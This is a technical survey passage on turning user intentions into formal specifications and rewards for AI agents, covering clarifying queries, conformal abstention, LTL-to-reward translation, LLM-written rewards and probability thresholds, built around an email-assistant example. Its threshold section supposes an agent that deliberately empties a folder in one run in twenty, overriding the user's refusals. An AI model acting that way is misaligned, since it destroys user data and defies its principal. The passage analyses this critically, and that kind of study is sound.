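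For the email assistant, the question might be, "The assistant deletes a tax return without asking. Is that allowed?" Answering no would rule out a formula that protects only newsletters. But if every candidate formula protected only newsletters, they would all allow the deletion, and the software would not generate the question. For rules about time, the software can present a short sequence of events. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops this approach for finite sequences, and its method can exclude sequences that are impossible in a given environment.

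Liu and colleagues raised the share of returned checks that were correct from 75% to 91.6% with Qwen2.5-Coder on their main set of 416 statements. With Claude Opus 4.8, the share rose less, from 90.6% to 92.6% on a subset. These figures are little evidence of whether asking the user helps, because only nine statements per model on the main set reached a question that could settle them, and the user was simulated by a program that had the right answers.

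Lahiri reports a study of TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers about inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs. In the study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

### Abstaining at a chosen error rate

A translator can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that use examples with known answers to decide when to trust a new one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, apply a version of it to temporal logic. They give each translation a suspicion score, based half on how much its back-translation differs from the instruction and half on how much five repeated translations disagree. The designer chooses a risk limit α, and the program sets the highest cut-off score for which

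(number of wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration examples. With 200 examples and α = 0.1, the cut-off can let through at most 19 wrong translations, since 20/201 is just under 0.1. The program withholds any new translation that scores above the cut-off.

The guarantee is that the probability of a translation being *both accepted and wrong* is at most α, measured over all instructions, including those for which the program abstains. In one of the experiments with α = 0.1, the program accepted 34.7% of translations. At that rate, it would accept about 347 translations out of 1,000, and the guarantee would allow 100 of those to be wrong, or about 29% of the formulas an agent would follow.

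The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- **The new instructions must resemble the calibration examples.** Formally, the two must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on instructions of medium difficulty and tested on harder ones, the risk rose to 12.3%. Screening out unfamiliar instructions reduced it to 7.6%, but in the reverse case, with calibration on the hard ones, the risk stayed at 15.1%.
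- **It holds only on average.** A particular set of calibration examples can produce a cut-off that exceeds the limit.
- **"Wrong" means different from a reference formula.** The benchmark has 114 instructions that appear with conflicting references, so no translation of these can match them all. If the people who wrote the references took "approved" to mean approval of a whole batch, the guarantee would apply to their reading and not the user's.

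*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds a formula piece by piece. It keeps a set of plausible options for each piece and has the user choose whenever there is more than one. The whole formula is correct with probability at least 1 − α, provided the instructions come from a single distribution and the user always picks the right option when it is in the set.

### How much to ask of the user

Lahiri proposes *intent formalization*, which lets people choose how much of their intention to make precise. The options range from a few tests to a complete specification. For the newsletter goal, they might look like this:

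| Type of specification | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Deleting an unapproved tax return is not allowed | Answer questions about single cases |
| Code contracts | Before each deletion, the program checks for an approval | Review short conditions |
| Logical contracts | Software proves that the program always obeys ¬delete(m) W yes(m) | Review logical formulas |
| Domain-specific language | Software generates the assistant from a complete mailbox policy | Settle every case in advance |

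Tests take little effort but check only the cases they include. More complete specifications cover more cases, but users have to understand what they are approving, and even experts make mistakes. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". But an automated test showed that an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists have elements in common.

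Complete specifications are most practical when someone has already worked out the details. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which has produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats from their published standards. A person who wants a tidier mailbox has no document that spells out the details.

Users may not have a settled intention. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who start with a vague request, such as a poem with an animal in it, and work out what they want during the conversation. A draft about a dog might make the user realize that the animal should be a pet. The user could not have asked for a pet earlier because they had not thought of it. *Conversations in Space* (2026) cites other research that also describes goals as emerging through interaction.

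This objection matters less if the user has a fixed intention and only left some of it unsaid. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) distinguishes a user who asks for a restaurant and later mentions being vegan from one who first wants to find a restaurant and then to book it. Good questions at the start could reveal that the first user is vegan, but the second user's change of task calls for a new specification. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) found that users in conversations about software requirements often gave new information in later rounds, as they revised or added to their requests.

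If the user hasn't decided what they want, the way a question is framed can shape the answer. Someone who first hears about a deleted tax return may insist on approving every message, while someone who first hears that approving each one means answering 400 questions may prefer to approve them in batches. Both answers would be sincere, but they lead to different formulas. The guarantee in *ConformalNL2LTL* would not apply, because it assumes that one option is already right. TiCoder lets users answer "undefined" as well as yes or no, so they can leave a case open until they have a view.

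## From logical specifications to reward functions

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms can't use a logical formula directly, even one the user has checked, because they learn from a numerical reward at every step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) outlines the usual conversion. A program turns the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, and defines rewards on the combination. The first two steps preserve the goal exactly, but the third often changes it.

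### Building the reward

An *automaton* has a fixed list of states and moves between them according to what happens at each step. An automaton for the rule ¬delete(m) W yes(m) needs three states. It starts in *waiting*, moves to *approved* if the user says yes to deleting m, and moves to *violated* if the assistant deletes m first. It never leaves *approved* or *violated*. A run satisfies the rule if the automaton never enters *violated*.

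Other goals require something to keep happening. "Always eventually check the mailbox", or G F check, means that the assistant never stops checking for good. In an automaton for this goal, each transition where the assistant checks the mailbox is *accepting*, and a run satisfies the formula if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. In the automaton for the approval rule, every transition that does not lead to *violated* is accepting.

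The program then runs the automaton alongside the environment. Each state of the resulting *product* pairs a state of the mailbox with a state of the automaton, so the state now records whether a message has been approved. This supplies the memory that an ordinary reward function lacks. A policy has the same chance of satisfying the formula in the product as in the original environment. But tracking approvals for 30 messages separately takes an automaton with 2³⁰ + 1 states, or about a billion.

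Finally, the designer assigns a reward of 1 to each accepting transition. The automaton and its rewards form a *reward machine*, a reward function with an internal state. Under a safety rule, the agent receives 1 for every safe step.

### How discounting changes the goal

Suppose the goal is "never enter the unsafe state", and the agent can choose between two plans. Plan A is safe for ten steps and then surely fails. Plan B fails at once with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe forever. With a discount factor γ, their expected totals are:

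- **Plan A:** 1 + γ + ... + γ⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)
- **Plan B:** 0.9/(1 − γ)

A scores higher than B whenever γ¹⁰ is below 0.1, or γ is below about 0.794. At γ = 0.7, A scores 3.24 and B scores 3, even though A never satisfies the goal and B satisfies it 90% of the time.

Designers usually choose a higher discount factor, such as 0.95 or 0.99, which would favor plan B here. But if A's failure comes after n steps instead of ten, the discount factor must exceed 0.1^(1/n) for B to score higher. That is about 0.977 for a delay of 100 steps and 0.998 for 1,000. At γ = 0.99, A scores higher once the delay reaches 230 steps. Since γⁿ shrinks towards zero for any γ below 1, no fixed discount factor works in every environment.

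Penalizing failure instead of rewarding safety gives the same threshold. With a penalty of 1 for entering the unsafe state, A loses γ¹⁰ and B loses 0.1 on average. A larger penalty multiplies both losses by the same factor, so it doesn't change the threshold either.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no cleverer choice of discounted reward solves the problem. They assume that the designer knows the environment's states, its actions, its starting state and which facts hold in each state, but not the transition probabilities P. A translation from a specification φ to a new specification φ′ is *optimality-preserving* if, for every possible P,

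Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ),

where M is the environment with those probabilities and Π_opt is the set of best policies. Every policy that is best for the reward must therefore be best for the formula, though the reward may exclude some policies that the formula counts as equally good.

Their first theorem is that no such translation to discounted rewards exists for the goal of eventually reaching a target. In the proof, an agent chooses between two routes. In the first case, the direct route always reaches the target and the other never does, so the reward must score the direct route higher by some margin. In the second case, the direct route fails 1% of the time, and the other is a queue that lets the agent through with a chance of 1 in 1,000 at each step. The queue is now the better choice because it eventually reaches the target with certainty. But at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for arriving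 makes the direct route worth 0.99 and the queue only about 0.09. The designer has to fix the reward without knowing which case is real, and any reward that is right in the first case is wrong in some version of the second. The theorem covers even rewards that depend on the agent's entire history, and Alur and colleagues note that the proof also adapts to safety goals.

Earlier methods they review do guarantee the right policy if the discount factor is high enough, but how high it must be depends on the unknown probabilities, just as the threshold above depends on the delay. Shao points out that it is unclear how to choose such settings in practice.

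The difficulty largely disappears if every run has the same known length. With runs of 200 steps, a reward machine can give nothing until the last step and then give 1 if no violation has occurred. Every successful run earns γ¹⁹⁹, so a policy's score is proportional to its chance of satisfying the formula, whatever the discount factor γ. This no longer holds if the agent can end a run early, because shorter successful runs would then earn more. A single late reward also slows learning, although the potential-based bonuses described earlier can help.

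### Average reward

For endless runs, a designer can use the long-run average reward per step, which doesn't favour early steps. Plan A's ten safe steps don't affect its long-run average, which is 0, while plan B's average is 0.9. Each average equals the plan's chance of satisfying the goal. Alur and colleagues prove that this works for every safety goal and every goal of reaching a target, even if the designer doesn't know the probabilities.

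G F check is harder to turn into a reward. Suppose the assistant can either start a background service that checks the mailbox at every step but has a 10% chance of never starting, or check the mailbox itself once every 1,000 steps without fail. A reward of 1 per check gives the service an average of 0.9 per step and the slow routine 0.001, although only the slow routine is certain to satisfy the formula. A reward machine could keep giving rewards for 100 steps after each check, but this raises the slow routine's average only to about 0.1. Alur and colleagues show that no finite reward machine whose only input is whether a check has occurred works in every environment. With finite memory, it can't always distinguish a long gap from a permanent stop.

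Earlier work left open whether a reward machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for every LTL formula. Its example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once shows why the machine needs memory. Without memory, a car that visits once and then drives around forever earns the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because they differ only in one early detour. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

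The general construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. A program searches the product for loops, which are sets of states where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula by taking one prescribed action in each state. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step inside such a loop, but if the agent departs from the prescribed action, it gives no reward from then on. Without that rule, an agent could collect rewards by staying near the mailbox and never checking it. The slow routine in the example now averages 1 per step, so it beats the service.

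If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records each one as the agent discovers it and recalculates the loops. An agent that has left a loop can earn rewards again after discovering a new transition. The proof shows that a policy's average reward is never higher than its chance of satisfying the formula, and that some policy earns an average reward equal to the best achievable chance. So if a policy's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, its chance of satisfying the formula is also within 0.01 of the best achievable.

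This translation preserves the best behaviour but not the full ranking of behaviours. An assistant that checks the mailbox every third step satisfies G F check, but it may earn an average reward of zero if the machine requires a check every second step.

The main results require different amounts of knowledge:

| Type of reward | What the designer must know besides the states, actions and labels | Goals it preserves |
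|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with γ fixed in advance | Nothing | Fails for some safety and reachability goals |
| Discounted, with γ chosen for the environment | Enough about the transition probabilities to set γ | All LTL goals |
| Average, with a machine that sees only labels | Nothing | Safety and reachability, but not "infinitely often" |
| Average, with a machine built around known loops | Which transitions are possible | All LTL goals |
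| Average, with a machine that records transitions | Nothing | All LTL goals |

The last option can require a very large machine. A product with ten states and two actions has 200 conceivable transitions, so the machine may need to distinguish up to 2²⁰⁰ sets of discovered transitions. If the designer already knows which transitions are possible, the machine can be about as small as the automaton. Both constructions assume that the environment is finite and that the agent can observe it fully. Few real mailboxes would meet these conditions.

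A correct reward also doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right policy in a reasonable time. Suppose one of two routines has a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step. Over an endless run it is certain to fail, but 99% of 10,000-step trials would show no failure. Alur and colleagues prove that, for safety goals, no learning algorithm can guarantee a limit on how many poor policies it will produce if that limit depends only on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. It eventually settles on optimal policies, but nobody can tell when it has.

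### What rewards and formulas can express

Some tasks can't be expressed by any ordinary reward function, even if the designer knows everything about the environment. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, where the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Similarly, a user might want an assistant to file receipts and invoices in separate folders, but not care which goes where. For both arrangements to be best, the two folders must earn equal reward for receipts and equal reward for invoices, but then putting everything in one folder scores just as well.

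To see how common such tasks are, they generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward function, and the proportion that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without any single function working in both. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a reward function for the task, even if a suitable one exists for each environment.

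*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. This is stricter than preserving only the best policy. The paper uses this standard because training often stops short of the best policy, so how the other policies rank matters too.

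Formulas can express strict safety under random choice, but discounted rewards can't. If an assistant presses a dangerous button with probability q at every step, the formula "never press" gives a value of 1 when q is zero and 0 otherwise, because any positive q makes a press certain eventually. Discounted rewards, including those from reward machines, can't produce this jump, because a small enough change in a policy changes its discounted value only slightly. Whether the jump is desirable depends on the user. The formula treats a one-in-a-million chance per step and a one-in-two chance per step as equally bad, though their effects over a week would be very different.

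Conversely, an ordinary reward function can strictly rank three policies whose results are certain, such as clearing all the approved newsletters, clearing half of them, and wiping the mailbox. An LTL formula only separates success from failure, so at least two of the policies must tie.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no format they studied is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current methods. Their results cover only policies that choose actions based on the current state. Some of the results also depend on generous assumptions, such as allowing a separate reward function for every possible transition.

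### Rewards written by language models

A designer can also skip the formula and have a language model write the reward from a plain-language description. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that this will make hand-written rewards obsolete. They focus on teams of agents, where deciding which agent deserves credit for a result is especially hard. In their view, "collaborate efficiently" conveys more of what people want than any weighted sum, and a language model has learned enough about collaboration to fill in the details. It can also revise the reward in response to the agents' behaviour, and people can review a plain-language objective more easily than a list of weights.

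Su and colleagues' main evidence is Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write reward code for 29 simulated robot tasks. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. But Eureka refined its rewards with feedback from training, so this result doesn't show how good the first translation was. They acknowledge that models can write plausible but unsafe rewards, and that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping.

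Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, test the translation without this feedback. They compare direct generation of reward code with a method called EARS, which uses a language model to judge outcomes. EARS works in two stages:

1. Two copies of a language model, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. They write code for each feature and estimate its likely range.
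2. A program invents pairs of outcomes within those ranges and chooses a pair on which the reward functions still under consideration disagree most. A language model reads the description of the goal and says which outcome is better. The program repeats this and fits a weight to each feature.

For the email assistant, the features might be the number of newsletters cleared and the number of unapproved deletions. If the model ranks 25 cleared newsletters with no unapproved deletions above 30 with one, the penalty for an unapproved deletion must be greater than the reward for clearing five newsletters.

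The tests simulated lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses for a diabetes patient, and a fleet of self-driving cars, with two "true" reward functions for each. Both methods used Gemini 3. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared how each generated reward function and the true one ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

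These are the average scores when both methods received a highly detailed description, written by a language model that had seen the true reward function:

| True reward function | Direct code | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, prioritizing health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
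| Insulin, prioritizing treatment cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, balancing speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, maximizing average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Direct generation did perfectly when the goal was a single quantity, average speed. It did badly on some goals with several parts, even when the description stated the trade-offs. In the first pandemic task, for example, the generated code ranked runs no better than chance, although the description said that an extra 1% of the population in critical condition was as bad as the strictest level of restrictions.

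Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried descriptions that a careful person might write without seeing the true reward. For the insulin task that prioritized health risks, EARS scored 0.85 and direct generation 0.27. They report one exception, the traffic task that balanced speed and safe distances, where EARS scored about zero and direct generation 0.27. Each average comes from only three runs, so small differences mean little.

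These results support part of the optimistic case. In the insulin task, the same model, given the same description, produced a much better reward by comparing outcomes than by writing the code itself, so the description evidently contained enough information. The results also weaken the claim that plain-language objectives make oversight easy, because a person could read and approve a sensible description without knowing that the reward derived from it ranks outcomes almost at random.

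The scores measure agreement in how runs are ranked, not how an agent trained on the reward would behave. With 500 runs, a score of 0.85 leaves roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 pairs in the wrong order. If those pairs include the best runs, the agent could learn the wrong policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the rewards, because finding the best policies in these environments would have taken too much computation. They also have not yet tested EARS with human judges, who might struggle to compare invented outcomes that could never occur.

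The choice of features also limits what EARS can express. Replacing the designed features with the environment's raw measurements lowered the score for one pandemic task from 0.94 to about zero. If the email assistant's features left out approval, no choice of weights could express the user's rule.

Even with the right features, weights can't fully express "delete nothing I have not approved", because the reward for clearing enough newsletters can outweigh any fixed penalty for an unapproved deletion, as with the button that emptied the whole folder. A designer can avoid this by keeping the rule as a formula and having a program block any action that would break it. The learned weights then only have to rank the permitted actions.

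## Goals written as probabilities

A designer can also write a goal as a probability distribution that gives better results higher probability. In this approach, called *control as inference*, the agent chooses its actions by inferring what it would probably have done if the task had gone well. Converting a reward function into such a distribution also requires a temperature and a prior.

### From rewards to probabilities

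Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary variable to each step that records whether the step was "optimal". The higher the reward, the more probable a yes. The agent assumes a yes at every step and infers which plan it followed. If the environment involves no chance, the result is

P(plan) ∝ prior(plan) × exp(total reward / α).

The prior is the probability of choosing the plan before considering the goal, and α is the temperature.

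Suppose two plans have equal priors and rewards of 1 and 0. At α = 1 their weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the agent picks the worse plan about 27% of the time (1/3.72). At α = 0.1 the weights are about 22,026 and 1, so it picks the worse plan about once in 22,000 choices. As α approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary reward maximizer.

The original reward function does not determine α. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing α by 10, so a rescaling that would not change an ordinary maximizer's choices can reduce a 27% error rate to almost zero.

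Levine shows that this agent maximizes expected reward plus α times *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. At α = 1, always choosing the better plan scores 1. Choosing it 73% of the time scores 1.31, with 0.73 from reward and 0.58 from entropy. Some randomness helps an agent explore while it learns, but a user who wants newsletters cleared has not asked the agent to sometimes choose the worse plan.

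The prior can matter even more. If the worse plan has a prior of 90%, the agent picks it 77% of the time at α = 1, as if that plan's reward were 2.2 higher. Equal priors also affect the choice, because they depend on how the designer lists the plans. With one plan that earns 1 and 99 that earn 0, the agent picks the good one only 2.7% of the time. If the designer lists the 99 bad plans as a single plan, that rises to 73%.

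Random outcomes cause a more serious error. Suppose archiving a folder earns 1, while a cleanup tool earns 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9, an average of −4. At α = 1 the tool's weight is 0.1e⁵ + 0.9e⁻⁵ ≈ 14.8, against 2.7 for archiving, so the agent uses the tool 85% of the time. This happens because the inference assumes success, and so treats the tool's good outcome as more likely than it is. Levine's correction lets the inference change the agent's policy but not the environment's probabilities. The weights then depend on the average rewards, and the agent uses the tool only 0.7% of the time.

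### Matching a distribution or maximizing a reward

Once a goal is a distribution, an agent can try to match it or simply aim for the most probable outcome. Suppose the target gives a tidy mailbox 73% and a cluttered one 27%. An agent that matches the target leaves the mailbox cluttered 27% of the time, even if it could always tidy it. An agent that treats the logarithm of each probability as a reward always tidies it. The two objectives differ only by an entropy term:

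−(divergence from target) = expected log-probability + entropy.

Matching and maximizing lead to the same behaviour if the target puts all its probability on the best outcome, which happens as the temperature α approaches zero. They also agree at higher temperatures if the agent takes the single most probable plan instead of sampling one, provided the priors are equal and outcomes don't depend on chance.

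Many developers train language models with an objective that amounts to matching a target distribution. The objective is the reward for the model's outputs minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy is the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. This is Levine's formula again, with the original model as the prior and β as the temperature. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward perfectly captured human preferences.

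Keeping the original model's variety is useful for writing but risky for side constraints. For example, if the original model deletes messages without asking 30% of the time, and asking first increases the reward by 1, the best policy at β = 1 still deletes without asking 14% of the time. For a rule such as "never use a curse word", Korbak and colleagues describe a different target distribution that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. A program can approximate this distribution by discarding each forbidden output and generating another.

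Training may not reach the theoretical optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that an explicit KL penalty may differ little in practice from stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. It cites an experiment in which, at a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward.

*Active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, builds the goal into the agent's predictions. The model gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers, and the agent acts to bring them about. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with Levine's approach, which keeps an unbiased world model and adds the goal as a separate variable. In an active-inference model, a 90% probability that the mailbox will be tidy may reflect what the agent wants as well as what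 it expects.

The two approaches also lead to different behaviour when the agent can't observe the state directly. Active inference rewards actions that are likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty, so an assistant might open messages just to learn what they contain. Control as inference doesn't reward this and explores only at random, although it favours states that produce unambiguous observations. If the agent can observe the state directly, active inference reduces to matching a target distribution. Millidge and colleagues also construct a variant of active inference that puts the bias in a different part of the model and has exactly the same objective as control as inference with fully observed states.

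### Turning a strict rule into a probability threshold

A requirement to obey a rule with probability at least 0.95 allows an agent to break the rule in up to one run out of twenty, by accident or on purpose. A run with one wrong deletion also counts the same as a run with a thousand.

An agent that maximizes reward under this requirement has a reason to fail as often as the requirement allows. In the earlier folder example, deleting approved newsletters one at a time earned about 9.5. If the threshold replaces the penalty for wrong deletions, pressing the button that empties the folder earns 30. Pressing it with probability 0.05 raises the average to about 10.5, so the best policy is to press it in one run out of twenty, overriding the user's refusals.

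The permitted failures also accumulate. If they are independent, the chance of no violation in n tasks is 0.95ⁿ:

| Number of tasks | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |

If failures are independent, a 95% chance of no violations in 100 tasks requires a success rate of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%, on each task. But failures may share a cause. If the only risk is a 5% chance that the assistant has misunderstood "approved" and will fail all 100 tasks, there is still a 95% chance of no violations, but the expected number of violations is five.

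Moral philosophers have debated the same conversion for absolute duties. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that every version has a serious flaw. Forbidding any risk of a violation rules out almost every action, while a rule that forbids only actions sure to violate the duty almost never applies. A threshold between these extremes can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. With a 5% limit, for example, an assistant could make either of two deletions that each carry a 4% risk, but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 8%.

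Applying the limit to an agent's whole history makes its duties depend on irrelevant facts. In Huemer's example, a jury that once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in its next case than a new jury would. Similarly, an assistant that had used up its allowance would have to stop deleting, but a replacement with a fresh allowance could continue.

Limiting the risk to each person separately is no better. Huemer notes that under a 10% limit, a soldier could not take a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent person but could destroy one of ten cities picked at random by a computer. Similarly, a 5% limit on the risk to each message would let an assistant erase one of twenty folders at random.

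In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses *stochastic dominance* to defend thresholds against the charge that any particular number is arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. Then someone who would rather watch a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house should help if the probability that they promised is at least 0.5. Tarsney treats this as a minimum standard and acknowledges that it is too lax for a judge who thinks there is a 49% chance that a defendant is innocent.

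Tarsney avoids the problem of accumulating risks by assessing each choice separately, but this has an awkward consequence in a case from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006). Two skiers are about to trigger avalanches that will kill other people, and a rescuer can stop the skiers only by shooting them. The probability of innocence is just below the threshold for each skier. On Tarsney's view, the rescuer may shoot both with a single bullet only if it would also be possible to shoot them separately.

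Huemer prefers to give a violation a large but finite weight and multiply that weight by the violation's probability. This handles accumulating risks consistently, but it turns the rule back into a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

### Exchanging probability for utility

The conversions above start from a known reward or rule, but an observer may know only an agent's preferences and want to recover its beliefs and values from them. In a theory developed by philosopher Richard Jeffrey and mathematician Ethan Bolker, more than one combination of beliefs and values can fit the same preferences.

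The theory applies to preferences between events, such as "the assistant deletes the message". An event's utility is the average utility of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities given that it does happen. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Bolker's result that the following change leaves every preference the same:

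P′ = P × (cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0, cU + d must be positive for every event, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. When c = 0, the transformation is the ordinary rescaling of utilities; otherwise, it changes the probabilities too.

To check this with numbers, let a = 3/4, b = 0, c = 1/4 and d = 1:

| Event | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
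| Deletes, and the user approves | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Deletes, and the user objects | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −3 |
| Keeps the message | 0.5 | −1 | 0.375 | −1 |
| Deletes, whatever the user thinks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.6 |

The last row follows from the first two. Originally, the user approves half of the deletions, so deleting is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. After the change, the user approves 0.5/0.625 = 80% of them, so deleting is worth 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Deleting the message is better than keeping it in both cases, and the change doesn't affect any other comparison between events in this example either.

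The transformation works because U′ increases whenever U does, and because P′U′ = P(aU + b), which still adds up correctly when separate events are combined.

The two assistants have identical preferences, even though their numbers make the original seem careless about the user's wishes and the other seem confident of knowing them. The original assistant expects the user to approve half of its deletions, and considers a wrong deletion 1 unit worse than keeping the message and a correct one 5 units better. The other assistant expects approval 80% of the time, and considers a wrong deletion 2 units worse and a correct one 2.5 units better.

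This matters when a developer copies utilities from one agent to another. Suppose a new assistant assigns a probability of 0.4 to the user approving a deletion. With the original utilities, deleting the message has an expected utility of 0.4, so the assistant deletes it. With the transformed utilities, deleting has an expected utility of −1.2 and keeping has −1, so the assistant keeps it. Developers can therefore safely copy utilities inferred from preferences only if they also copy the matching probabilities.

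### Whether preferences can reveal values

Abram Demski's essay *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* presents the same result geometrically. Each event is an arrow whose horizontal part is its probability and whose vertical part is its probability times its utility. The arrow's slope is the event's utility, and combining separate events means adding their arrows. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and utilities but preserves the order of preference, as long as the probabilities stay positive. Demski suggests that probability and utility may be meaningless in isolation, and that probabilities might partly measure how much an agent cares about each possible world.

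One reply is that observers can ask about more preferences. Suppose the assistant must choose between keeping the message and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of a correct deletion and a three-in-four chance of a wrong one. The gamble is worth −0.5 with the original utilities, so the assistant accepts it, but −1.875 with the transformed ones, so it refuses. Most versions of expected utility theory include preferences over all such gambles, which is why they determine probabilities uniquely. Broome notes that some of these gambles are causally impossible, since no coin toss can determine tomorrow's weather, and the assistant's gamble has the same problem because a coin toss can't determine what a user wants.

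Preferences between events are enough on their own to determine the agent's probabilities if its utilities have no upper or lower limit. Then cU + d can stay positive for every event only if c = 0, so the probabilities can't change. But an observer would need some reason to think the agent's utilities were unlimited in both directions.

Some readers of Demski's essay object that the new "probabilities" may not be beliefs. In the essay's example, a traveller choosing between two paths thinks two possible worlds are equally likely, whichever path they take. After the rotation, taking the left path becomes evidence about which world the traveller is in, although the choice doesn't affect that. An axiom requiring the worlds to be independent of the traveller's choice would rule this out, and Leonard Savage's decision theory makes a similar assumption. Demski regards such axioms as cheating, because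 they exclude the rotation by assumption.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived probabilities from conditions on coherent belief before introducing utilities. An observer can similarly examine an agent's forecasts as well as its choices. If the assistant accurately predicts other events and forecasts that the user will approve 50% of its deletions, the original numbers describe it better than the ones that imply 80%.

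Demski later agreed that the geometric picture mainly conveys an intuition and is not a practical model of agents. On this view, an agent can have an expected value for every event without an underlying utility function that scores complete descriptions of the world. The essay also acknowledges that the theory may be unrealistic in requiring preferences between any two events, including events the agent can't control.

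## From logical rules to neural networks in neurosymbolic systems

Logical rules apply to symbols such as "approved" or "red light", but an agent receives emails and camera images. A neurosymbolic system connects the two by using a neural network to turn each input into probabilities for a list of symbols, often called *concepts*. A reasoner then applies fixed rules to those symbols to reach a decision. People write the rules, but the network learns during training what each symbol stands for, so a rule's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same.

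Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop if and only if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. The training data usually gives only the correct decision for each image, because labelling every symbol is expensive. A training step might go like this:

1. The network processes an image and gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2.
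2. The reasoner treats the two as independent. The probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.
3. The correct decision is "stop", so the loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.083. It would be zero if the probability were 1.
4. The program calculates how each symbol affects the result. Raising "red light" by 0.01 makes "stop" 0.008 more probable, while raising "pedestrian" by 0.01 adds only 0.001.
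5. The program adjusts the network's weights accordingly, which mainly strengthens "red light".

None of these steps checks which object is in the image. If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, the update still mainly trains the network to report a red light.

### Making a rule differentiable

Step 4 only works if the reasoner's output changes smoothly with the probabilities, but classical logic has only true and false. *Fuzzy logic* allows any degree of truth from 0 to 1. If P has truth value p and Q has truth value q, one common version of "if P then Q" has the truth value

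1 − p + pq.

When p and q are 0 or 1, this matches ordinary logic, since it is 0 only if P is true and Q is false.

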